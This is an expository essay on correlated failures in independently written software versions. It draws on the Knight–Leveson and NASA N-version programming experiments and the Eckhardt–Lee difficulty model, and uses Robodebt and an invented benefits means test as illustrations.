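# Correlated failures in independently developed software and the limits of design diversity

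## Why several versions might protect against one wrong rule

Design diversity is a way of guarding against software mistakes. Several teams build a program for the same job without talking to one another, and the programs run side by side in the hope that when one goes wrong, the others will not. Engineers took up the idea in the 1970s, and some railway signalling systems and airliners have used it since. Its value depends on whether programs written by different people go wrong on different occasions. The same question now comes up in offices where software applies legal rules to people's claims and where AI models have started to judge cases.

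When a hundred caseworkers apply a rule by hand, a few will misread it, and their mistakes will mostly affect only the cases they handle. A program that replaces all hundred applies a single reading to every case that matches. If that reading is wrong, everyone in the same circumstances gets the same wrong answer, and there is no colleague whose different answer might reveal the mistake.

Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government introduced in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments, shows how many people one calculation can affect. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an automated process took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had declared. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would seem to have earned income while on benefits. *Robodebt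 Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, reports that a Royal Commission found the results were often wrong and the method broke the rules for calculating income in Australia's social security law. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based even partly on this averaging. The Prime Minister's statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

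### An invented means test

Means testing routinely involves converting uneven earnings into income for a fixed period, and competent people do it differently. In SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, a federal rule quoted by the State of Connecticut (2022) lets a state multiply weekly pay by 4.3, use the conversion from its cash-assistance programme, or use the exact monthly figure if it can anticipate one. Massachusetts multiplies by 4.333, under *Income Averaging* in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, and Pennsylvania multiplies by 4.0, according to FRAC's *SNAP and Low-Income Wage Earners*. A worker who earns $400 a week can therefore lawfully be assessed as having a monthly income of $1,733 in Massachusetts and $1,600 in Pennsylvania.

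Suppose a benefit has one rule and no options: a worker qualifies if monthly income is $1,700 or less. To find monthly income, the agency adds up the past four weeks' wages, excluding one-off payments, divides by four even if some weeks brought no pay, and multiplies by 52/12, the number of weeks in an average month. The agency could have one team write the program, or it could have three teams each write a version without contact with the others, run all three on every claim and use the majority result.

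Each of the three programs is a *version*. The *specification* is the document that sets out the rule for all three teams. The *voter* is the component that collects the outputs and passes on the answer that at least two versions share. Suppose that version A is correct, version B divides by the number of paydays and so skips the weeks without pay, and version C counts one-off payments as wages. Version B's mistake is easy to make. For SNAP, Connecticut has its staff average fluctuating pay by dividing by the number of pay dates, so a programmer who had worked on that system would bring the habit along.

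The mistakes in B and C are *faults*, defects that exist in a version whether or not anybody notices them. A *failure* is a wrong output on a particular input, here a wrong decision on a particular claim. A version can contain a fault for years and fail only when a claim triggers it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a fault dormant until it causes an error in the system's internal state. Many such errors never reach the output.

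| Pay over the past four weeks | Version A (correct) | Version B | Version C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600, $0, $500, $460 | $1,690: accept | $2,253: refuse | $1,690: accept | accept |
| $380 every week, plus a one-off $200 | $1,647: accept | $1,647: accept | $1,863: refuse | accept |
| $600, $0, $500, $460, plus a one-off $200 | $1,690: accept | $2,253: refuse | $1,907: refuse | refuse (wrong) |

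All three workers qualify. With version B alone, the agency would refuse every claimant like the worker with an unpaid week and no one-off payment. With three versions, that worker gets the benefit because A and C outvote B. But the worker with both an unpaid week and a one-off payment is refused by two votes to one, because B and C both fail on that claim. This is a *coincident failure*, in which two or more versions fail on the same input. It happens here even though the faults in B and C are unrelated and their income figures differ by almost $350.

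The three teams cannot catch a wrong rule in the specification, however well they work, because each team will build that rule and the vote will be unanimous. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. Robodebt was a failure of this kind. The scheme was designed to use averaging, so three careful teams with the same instructions would have delivered three versions that averaged. Several versions can protect claimants against a misreading of the shared specification, but protecting them against an error in it requires more than one reading of the law before the specification is written.

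### The arithmetic of a majority

The remedy comes from hardware. The mathematician John von Neumann analysed it in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, where he asked how to get dependable results from components that sometimes malfunction. One of his building blocks was the "majority organ", a component with three inputs whose output matches the value shared by at least two of them.

The promise is easy to work out. Let each of three versions fail on a given claim with probability p, and let the failures be independent, so that knowing that one version has failed tells you nothing about the others. The chance that a particular pair fails while the remaining version gets it right is p²(1 − p). There are three possible pairs, which gives 3p²(1 − p). The chance that all three fail is p³. The majority is wrong in any of these cases, so it fails with probability

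3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.01, this comes to 0.000298. An agency with 100,000 claims would make about 30 wrong decisions instead of the 1,000 it would make with a single version.

At IBM, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived the same formula for computers meant for space and military use. They wrote it in terms of reliability, the probability R that a module works, so that the voted trio works with probability 3R² − 2R³. They also noted that voting helps most where the parts are already good. When p is 0.001, the majority fails over 300 times less often than one version. When p is 0.1, it fails fewer than four times less often. There is no gain when p is 0.5, and above that voting makes failure more likely. In one of their examples, a computer has to run for as long as its mean time to failure, and its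 probability of doing so is only 0.37. By the formula, triplicating the whole machine would lower that to about 0.31, while splitting it into 60 modules and triplicating each one raises it to 0.95.

Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed, among other things, that the voting circuits never fail and that module failures are statistically independent. When they dropped the first assumption and gave the voting circuits a reliability of 0.999, the number of modules the same machine needed rose only from 60 to 67. They kept the independence assumption throughout. Von Neumann also adopted this simpler assumption for the occasion, though he remarked that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another.

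Without independence, the failure rate of the individual versions doesn't determine the failure rate of the majority. Suppose again that three versions each fail on 1% of 100,000 claims, for a total of 3,000 failures. The majority is wrong only when at least two versions fail on the same claim. If no two versions ever do, the majority is never wrong. In the worst case, every failure coincides with exactly one other, and the majority is wrong on 1,500 claims, compared with 1,000 for a single version. The figure of 30 comes from assuming that the versions fail independently.

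If a part burns out in one of three identical circuits, the other two will probably still be intact and can outvote it. But three copies of version B would all divide by the number of paydays, so they would fail on the same 1,000 claims and the voter would never detect a disagreement. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that copying a component also copies its design faults, so an input that triggers such a fault in one copy triggers it in all of them. The natural defence is to add different code.

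### N-version programming and its conjecture

Checking a calculation by having someone else repeat it is far older than software. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner about Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner recommended giving the same computation to separate, independent computers, who were then people, and thought the check would be even stronger if they used different methods. Babbage wrote in 1837 that one could arrange a complicated formula in two distinct ways, prepare a set of cards for each, and be "quite secure" of the answer if the results agreed.

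Algirdas Avizienis began work on a modern form of the idea at the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 1975. He adapted majority voting from hardware to deal with faults in software. His group first called the method "redundant programming" and renamed it *N-version programming* within two years. Liming Chen and Avizienis described it in papers of 1977 and 1978. N teams, where N is at least two (three in the invented means test), write functionally equivalent programs from the same specification. The programs then run together under a procedure that compares their outputs and looks for a consensus.

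In 1984, Avizienis also suggested that combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification testing might produce highly reliable software for less money. This is risky because, by the formula above, voting helps less as the versions get worse.

The case for using several versions rested on what Avizienis openly called a conjecture. At first it held that independent programming efforts would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults in two or more versions. By 1985 it held that independent effort would make it unlikely for leftover faults to cause similar errors at the same cross-check point, where the voter compares results. The later wording is more relevant because the voter compares results, not faults, but it covers only similar errors. Versions B and C calculate $2,253 and $1,907 for the same worker, so a voter comparing income figures would have three different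 numbers and no majority. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that a system like this gives a wrong result only when the coinciding errors are similar. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that the purpose of voting is to keep a service going, which is impossible once most versions have failed, "no matter how they fail". That seems right for an aircraft in flight. A benefits office can hand a claim without a majority to a caseworker, but only if the voter compares the figures and not merely the decisions.

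Avizienis describes the UCLA group's procedures for keeping programming teams independent. The teams may not contact one another directly. They send written questions to a coordinating team, which replies either to the team that asked or to all of them, and the project keeps the messages so that it can search them if related faults turn up later. The procedures aim to close off "fault leaks", the routes by which one mistake ends up in several versions. His examples include casual conversation, e-mail, common flaws in training, shared manuals and a faulty compiler that several teams use. Avizienis also warns that an ambiguity in the specification can push otherwise independent teams towards related faults. A project manager can forbid conversation, but it is much harder to find programmers who haven't had similar educations, and harder still to stop them from finding the same paragraph confusing.

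*Independent development* means that the builders do not communicate, while *independent failure* is a statistical property of the finished programs. If versions B and C each fail on 1% of claims, independent failure means that both fail on 1% of 1%, or ten claims in 100,000. B and C can miss that figure even if their teams never communicate. Workers with irregular jobs may well have both unpaid weeks and one-off payments, in which case the two faults will occur together on far more than ten claims. Littlewood and colleagues describe the reasoning behind design diversity as a chain: people work differently, so the programs differ, so the programs fail on different inputs. Only that last step protects a claimant, and checking that the teams worked separately does not verify it.

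Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, separates two assumptions behind the case for N-version programming. The modest one is that separate development yields different faults and so makes coincident failures rarer. The much stronger one is that the failures are independent, so that their probabilities can be multiplied. The formula 3p² − 2p³ requires the stronger assumption. Avizienis conjectured only that similar errors would have a low probability, and as Knight and Leveson point out in their reply, nobody can test that claim unless "low" is given a number. Statistical independence can be tested because the versions' individual failure rates predict how often they should fail together, and anyone with enough versions and inputs can count how often they do.

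In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether keeping programmers apart is enough to make their programs fail independently. It was not enough for the programs they tested. The debate over what this result implies continues, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) discusses a repeat of the experiment in which language models wrote the versions.

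## The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, designed their experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Earlier experiments on N-version programming could not show whether they do. In two of them, according to Knight and Leveson, the researchers counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed on it, so they could have missed mistakes the versions shared. Others found common faults but could not tell whether there were more than chance would produce.

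### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar, checks fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is that a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Other inputs determine which conditions matter and how they combine.

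The Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina had already used the problem in a study with three versions and had found ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson drew on that experience to rewrite the specification. They later judged that it caused none of the common faults they found.

Nine graduate and advanced undergraduate students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. They knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with one another, but they could consult textbooks and mathematicians. They sent questions by e-mail, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone got the answer. Each student had fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging.

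Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, with a different set for each program. If all the programs had been tested on the same inputs, the test would have filtered out some of the shared faults that the experiment was meant to detect, because any fault those inputs triggered would have been removed from every version.

Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 versions on a million randomly generated inputs. For each input, a version had to produce 241 yes-or-no results: the launch decision, the fifteen conditions and a 15-by-15 table of combinations. The researchers recorded a failure if any result differed from that of a reference program, or if the version crashed. They regarded each input as an unusual radar event. If such events came once every ten minutes, a million would represent about twenty years of use.

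The results depend on the reference program being correct. It had already been through several million test cases in the earlier study, but it could still have been wrong on some inputs. No more than eight versions ever disagreed with it on the same input, so on every input at least nineteen agreed with it. If the reference program was wrong on one of those inputs, at least nineteen versions made the same mistake, which would be a far worse coincident failure than any the researchers recorded.

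### Testing for independence

The individual programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, or on about 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. Most of the students had underestimated how reliable their programs were.

Some coincident failures would occur even among independent versions, so Knight and Leveson had to work out how many to expect. Let p₁ be the failure rate of version 1, p₂ that of version 2, and so on up to p₂₇. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is the product of their individual chances of success:

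P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

For version 1 to be the only one that fails, its factor (1 − p₁) in this product has to be replaced by p₁, which gives P₀p₁/(1 − p₁). Adding up the same expression for every version gives the probability that exactly one fails:

P₁ = P₀[p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

In all remaining cases, two or more versions fail together:

Pmore = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

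The paper does not give values for these quantities, but its list of failures is enough to calculate them. P₀ is about 0.98117, P₁ about 0.01871 and Pmore about 0.000127. If the versions failed independently, a million inputs would therefore produce about 127 coincident failures. (Working backwards from the paper's test result gives 126.) The experiment produced 1,255, about ten times as many.

To rule out luck, the researchers compared the excess with the variation that chance would cause. With K for the number of inputs on which two or more versions failed and n for the number of inputs, they calculated

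z = (K − nPmore) / √(nPmore(1 − Pmore)).

The denominator is the standard deviation, here about 11 inputs. The resulting z was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

The excess is far greater for larger groups of versions. Three or more versions failed together on 704 of the million inputs, whereas less than one such input would be expected if the versions had failed independently at the same rates. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

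Versions from different universities failed on the same inputs, so habits that students picked up from the same teachers cannot fully explain the joint failures. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities. The paper lists how often each Virginia version failed together with each Irvine version. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs too. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together on 0.3 inputs on average. A majority vote among version 8, version 20 and any third version could never do better than version 8 alone.

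By contrast, 54 of the 90 cross-university pairs in which both versions failed at some point never failed together. Because failures were so rare, this is roughly what one would expect from independent versions. The dependence was therefore concentrated in certain groups of versions, and nobody could have told before the million runs which ones to avoid.

### Shared faults and unrelated ones

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults. Some were ordinary slips. One version, for example, failed on 1,297 inputs because its programmer typed the index i instead of j. By their preliminary count, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. The paper describes two of these shared faults.

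One fault arose where the specification required programs to compare angles and four programmers compared the cosines instead. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision. Near 0 and 180 degrees, the cosine barely changes as the angle does, so two different angles can have cosines that the programs treat as equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

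The other was a missing case in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at one end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. One version failed on 231 inputs because of the omission. Another failed on only 37, all among the 231. The same mistake affected the two programs differently because it interacted with the rest of their algorithms.

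These examples show that counting shared faults is a poor way to estimate coincident failures. Four versions shared the cosine fault, but it almost never made two of them fail together. In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found apparently different logical errors that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson add in their reply that some of these faults were in completely unrelated parts of the programs. This puzzled the researchers until they looked at what the programs had to compute for those inputs. Certain inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once.

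An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three radar points lie on a straight line. One version measures the angle at the middle point and overlooks the 180-degree case. A second version handles that condition correctly, but for another condition it calculates the circle through the same three points with a formula that divides by the area of their triangle. The area is zero, so the program crashes. The two programmers made different mistakes in code for different conditions, yet both versions fail on the same input. One unusual feature, the straight line, is enough to cause both failures, whereas versions B and C in the invented means test failed together only on claims with two unusual features.

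Brilliant and colleagues also found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which they took as a sign that some parts of the problem were harder than others. They concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. Proponents of N-version programming had been disputing this for several years.

### The dispute with Avizienis's group

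Knight and Leveson's critics were attacking a narrow conclusion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence for the particular problem their students had programmed and said they did not know whether the result extended to other problems. They did not conclude that N-version programming fails to work or that nobody should use it. They suggested that a system with more versions might still be reliable enough if its designers predicted its reliability with a model that allowed for coincident failures. In the journal version, which they quote in their reply, they advised engineers to defer using the method in crucial systems "if the reliability analysis of the system has been performed assuming independence of failures". The experiment also did not test whether several versions are a better use of money than more testing of one.

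Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They mainly objected that Knight and Leveson had not really tested N-version programming. Avizienis counted his group's rules for running and separating the teams as part of the method. He wrote that the experiment had measured only a "casual programming process", and conjectured that rigorous use of his procedures would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance.

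Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's published definition and the methods of earlier experiments at UCLA. Their isolation rules matched those of UCLA's latest study, and some of their programmers had been 3,000 miles apart and had never met. They had let the students choose a development method, which is different from having none. They also pointed to the quality of the programs, which had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an experiment by Kelly. They conceded that Kelly may have chosen his 100 inputs to be difficult.

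Avizienis also doubted that students doing a class project were a fair sample. The programmers in UCLA's latest study had worked in pairs for twelve weeks over the summer, on a full-time salary. Knight and Leveson replied that these programmers were students too, and that it was hard to see why a salary or a partner would stop people from making similar mistakes. Professionals might well produce different results, but not necessarily fewer coincident failures, since students' mistakes could be more random. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, but the failures of that participant's version were correlated with those of a version by a Virginia student who had none.

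Joseph thought 200 acceptance cases were far too few and called testing with random inputs "completely unacceptable" for life-critical systems. Knight and Leveson said he had misunderstood the purpose of both. The students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 cases only checked that a version was good enough to enter the experiment. The million random inputs simulated years of use, in a mix that people at Boeing considered realistic. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not have been enough for life-critical software, but said no one had shown that more testing would remove the faults that cause correlated failures. When Timothy Shimeall and Leveson compared methods on eight versions of another program, extensive testing was unlikely to find those faults. A person who overlooks a case when writing a program may overlook it again when writing the tests.

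The critics' best evidence was a UCLA study in which teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Before acceptance, the researchers removed 82 faults, of which only one pair was identical. Later testing revealed five more faults, including one identical pair. Avizienis and Lyu concluded that similar errors rarely occurred at the same time, and that this contradicted the 1986 result.

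Knight and Leveson replied that a count of identical faults cannot establish whether failures coincide. The UCLA papers reported no failure rates and no test of independence. Knight and Leveson also questioned how diverse the six UCLA programs were. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, while theirs was six pages long and left such choices to the programmer. Avizienis had cited those page counts as evidence that the 1986 problem was too small to allow much diversity, but Knight and Leveson argued that the longer specification left less room for it.

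Kelly had objected that Knight and Leveson treated all 241 results as a single unit in the vote. A master's student at Virginia repeated the voting element by element and got the same outcome. Avizienis disputed the word "experiment", because it implies that others can repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had published the procedure and the specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) has since repeated the experiment with AI systems writing the programs.

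Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about what they tested. Their critics were defending a more demanding process than the one Avizienis had originally described, and they offered no measurements of coincident failure to show that it worked better. But the 1986 data do not rule out that a stricter process would have reduced the correlation. Testing this required a second experiment, which was already under way.

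### The NASA four-university experiment

NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a second-generation experiment, and people from both sides of the dispute took part. *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) describes how the plan changed. The organisers first wanted to find out whether a fault-tolerant system is more reliable than a conventional one that costs the same to build, but that would have required more programs than they could pay for. They decided instead to produce as many versions of one program as possible, to test them for independence and to estimate the reliability of N-version systems built from them. Knight and Kelly drafted the development rules together.

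In the summer of 1985, forty graduate students working in pairs wrote twenty versions of a program, five at each of four universities: North Carolina State, UCLA, Illinois and Virginia. The organisers chose several universities partly because they expected diverse backgrounds to help avoid correlated errors. The program had to calculate the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors mounted on four faces of a solid. It also had to recognise when a sensor had failed and continue without it.

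The testing was much more extensive than in 1986. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, report three stages. The acceptance test used 75 cases. The certification stage used about 1,200 further cases, most of them designed to test extreme and special values, and twenty other programmers corrected the faults these revealed. The final stage simulated operation on more than 900,000 inputs.

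Flaws in the specification led fifteen of the twenty teams to introduce the same fault. The organisers amended the specification before certification, and no new faults of this kind appeared in the final stage. Certification exposed a fault in the project's reference program.

In that stage, Vouk and McAllister ran the certification cases on the versions that had just passed acceptance, and up to six versions produced the same wrong value for the acceleration, the program's most important output. These identical answers came from several faults acting together, not from a single shared fault. This result bears on the argument that differing wrong answers cannot win a vote.

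*Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) gives the counts for the final stage. The table shows them alongside those from the 1986 experiment. The 1986 figures for no failure and for a single failure were calculated from the published totals.

| Versions failing on the same input | Launch program, 27 versions | Navigation program, 20 versions |
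|---|---|---|
| None | 983,539 | 845,268 |
| 1 | 15,206 | 53,933 |
| 2 | 551 | 21,173 |
| 3 | 343 | 77 |
| 4 | 242 | 145 |
| 5 | 73 | 81 |
| 6 | 32 | 42 |
| 7 | 12 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Total inputs | 1,000,000 | 920,746 |

In the NASA experiment, two or more versions failed together on 21,545 inputs. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests there would have been fewer than 3,000 such inputs if the versions had failed independently. Three or more failed together on 372 inputs, compared with about a dozen at most under independence. The main analysis, *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), compares reliability estimates from a model of dependent failures with estimates that assume independence. Knight and Kelly were co-authors. According to Knight and Leveson, the group reached the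 same conclusion about independence as they had.

Nearly all of the 21,173 joint failures by two versions involved the same two programs, one from UCLA and one from Illinois. Walker and Caglayan found that both programs left the best estimate of acceleration unset after a system failure, but this shared mistake never made them fail on the same input. The joint failures must have come from the Illinois version's copy of that mistake coinciding with a different fault in the UCLA version, a wrongly initialised variable that caused 49,323 failures. So the largest block of coincident failures in the experiment came from two faults that the analysts classed as unrelated. Without this pair the total would be far smaller, though the 372 inputs on which three or more versions failed would still be well above what chance would produce.

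Other versions failed together because their programmers had overlooked the same situation. To find a faulty sensor, the program compares the four faces in pairs, which gives six comparisons. If one face is bad, the three comparisons that involve it should fail. Three teams assumed that any three failed comparisons must have a face in common. Five teams did not properly handle four failed comparisons, mostly because they thought this could never happen. Teams at UCLA, Illinois and Virginia made these mistakes. Walker and Caglayan concluded that using different sites was not enough to reduce related errors significantly.

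A later repetition gives more support to the critics' case for a better process. In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the same navigation program in C. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, ran the accepted versions on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty versions never failed. Two versions failed together on 57 of the inputs, and no input made three fail. The published failure rates imply about 63 joint failures if the versions failed independently, so the test that Knight and Leveson used would not have rejected independence. This evidence is weak, because only four versions failed at all and the total hides differences between pairs. One pair failed together on 25 inputs, compared with about 8 expected under independence, and another pair never failed together, compared with about 17 expected.

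Cai and colleagues, who included Lyu, a critic of the 1986 experiment, credit the improvement to a stable specification, better-trained programmers and a cleaner development protocol. But the teams had made many of the same mistakes before acceptance testing removed them. Four teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits. Eleven of the twenty NASA teams had missed the same step seventeen years earlier, on another continent and in another programming language.

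## Why some inputs defeat most versions

The Hong Kong students who repeated the NASA teams' mistake had little in common with them except the task. In the model Eckhardt and Lee had already published in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), programs fail together more often than they would by chance if some parts of the task are harder than others, even if their programmers have nothing but the task in common.

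### The difficulty function

Imagine all the programmers an agency might hire, and imagine that each of them writes a version from the same specification. On any particular input x, some share of these programs fails. That share is the *difficulty function*, θ(x). It is also the probability that a program picked at random fails on x. An input with θ(x) = 0 defeats nobody, while one with θ(x) = 0.6 defeats 60% of the programs. (Eckhardt and Lee called θ the "intensity of coincident errors", and later authors speak of difficulty.)

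Some inputs turn up more often than others. Let X be an input drawn at random in the proportions in which inputs occur in real use. A random program then fails on a random input with probability

p = E[θ(X)],

where E stands for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs.

Now pick two programs at random, without letting the first choice affect the second. This is how Eckhardt and Lee represent independent development. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), whatever the other does, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

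P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²].

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Here that means Var(θ) = E[θ(X)²] − p², and therefore

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

If two versions failed independently, they would both fail with probability p². A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value on every input that occurs, so versions fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Failures are correlated even if most inputs defeat none of the programs and a few defeat a small share of them.

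Independently developed versions can have correlated failures for the same reason that two coins can have correlated tosses. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks one of the two conditions with equal probability and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but if an observer who doesn't know the condition sees one coin land tails, the condition that favours tails becomes more likely, and the observer should expect tails from the other coin with probability 0.52.

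In the same way, one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard. Once one version has failed, the probability that the other fails too is

p + Var(θ)/p.

Whether versions fail independently depends on how much θ varies across inputs, not on how large it is. If θ were 0.3 on every input, the versions would be very unreliable but would still fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee warn against taking a low θ as a sign of independence.

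### A hard one per cent

In the invented means test, version B skips weeks without pay. Suppose this mistake changes the decision on 1% of claims, 30% of available programmers would make it, and everybody gets the other 99% of claims right. Then θ is 0.3 on that 1% and 0 on the rest, and p = 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003.

If 1% of claims are hard and each version fails on a hard claim with probability 0.3, two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009. Independence predicts 0.003² = 0.000009, which is a hundred times less. More generally, if all failures fall on a fraction q of the inputs, and each version fails on each of those inputs with probability θ, two versions fail together with probability qθ², while independence predicts q²θ². The ratio is 1/q, so it depends only on the share of hard inputs. Better programmers would lower both probabilities, but the ratio would stay at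 100 if q stayed at 1%.

For three versions, the formula 3p² − 2p³ still works when applied to each input separately, with θ(x) in place of p. On a hard claim, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.3² − 2 × 0.3³ = 0.216, so the overall failure rate is 0.00216. Out of 100,000 claims, the agency would on average get 300 wrong with one version and 216 wrong with three, so paying for two more programs would remove 28% of the errors. If the agency had assumed that the versions fail independently, it would have expected fewer than three errors with three versions.

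The general formula for an odd number N of versions is

P(majority fails) = E[ Σ C(N, k) θ(X)ᵏ (1 − θ(X))ᴺ⁻ᵏ ],

where k runs from (N + 1)/2 to N and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. Eckhardt and Lee, like Knight and Leveson, count every wrong majority as a failure, even if the wrong answers differ from one another.

In the model's main illustration, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. The rest cause between 1% and 10% of programs to fail, with harder inputs being rarer. A single version fails on about two inputs in 10,000 (2 × 10⁻⁴). Using five versions reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence formula predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below 10⁻⁹ takes 17 versions under the model, compared with five if versions failed independently.

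In another of their examples, a single version fails on average on only 5.5 inputs in a million, but one input in 100,000 defeats 15% of the programs. Reducing the failure probability of a vote below 10⁻⁹ takes 21 versions. That is more than in the main illustration, even though these programs are almost forty times more reliable on average, because a large vote fails mostly on the hardest inputs.

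### When more versions make the vote worse

If θ(x) is above 0.5, most programs get x wrong, so adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely, whereas below 0.5 it makes a correct majority more likely. Suppose that 60% of programmers, instead of 30%, would skip the unpaid weeks. A single version then fails with probability 0.006, three versions with probability 0.00648 and five with probability 0.00683. As the number of versions grows, the failure rate approaches 0.01, and the chance of a correct decision for a claimant with an unpaid week falls from 40% with one version to almost zero.

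This puts a floor under the failure rate. A very large number of versions will get the majority wrong on every input with θ above 0.5 and on half of those with θ at exactly 0.5, so the failure rate approaches

P(θ > 0.5) + ½ P(θ = 0.5).

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples the floor is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and no number of versions can take the system below it.

If a version's probability of failure is above 0.5 on some hard inputs and below 0.5 on others, an intermediate number of versions can work best. The table gives the average number of wrong majority votes per million inputs for two invented tasks. In both tasks, one version fails with probability 0.003 and two fail together with probability 0.0009.

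| Versions voting | θ = 0.3 on 1% of inputs | θ = 0.6 on 0.2% of inputs and 0.1 on 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 2,160 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 1,631 | 1,519 |
| 7 | 1,260 | 1,470 |
| 9 | 988 | 1,483 |
| Without limit | 0 | 2,000 |

In the right-hand column, the first few extra versions nearly eliminate errors on the inputs with θ = 0.1. Adding more then gains little on those inputs, while errors on the inputs with θ = 0.6 keep becoming more common, so seven versions are best. Seven is also the best number in one of Eckhardt and Lee's own examples. In another, a larger vote helps at first but eventually does worse than a single version.

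They also proved that voting does at least as well, on average, as a single version if values of θ above 0.5 are no more common than the values equally far below it. This condition requires, for example, that 0.6 be no more common than 0.4, and 0.9 no more common than 0.1. A task meets the condition if no input defeats more than half of the programs.

Eckhardt and Lee called their example with θ = 0.6 "perhaps highly unlikely". That may be right for programs that have passed serious testing. In the 1986 experiment, no input caused more than eight of the 27 versions to fail. But a misleading specification can put θ above one half. Flaws in the NASA specification led fifteen of the twenty teams to the same fault, so inputs that triggered it would have had a θ of about 0.75 before the organisers amended the specification.

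None of the distributions in these examples comes from data. Eckhardt and Lee invented theirs because nobody had measured how θ varies in a real task, and they said that only empirical data could show how serious the effect is. The contrast between 17 versions and five therefore illustrates how wrong the independence formula can be, but it does not predict results for any actual system. Measuring θ(x) requires running many separately written programs on the same input, and few projects will ever have more than three such programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the variance cannot be estimated for a new development. Outside such projects, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, explored difficulty functions using 36,123 programs written to one specification.

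### Condorcet's jury

The Marquis de Condorcet studied majority votes two centuries before anyone applied them to software. His jury theorem of 1785 concerns votes on a question with a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then, for groups with an odd number of members, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

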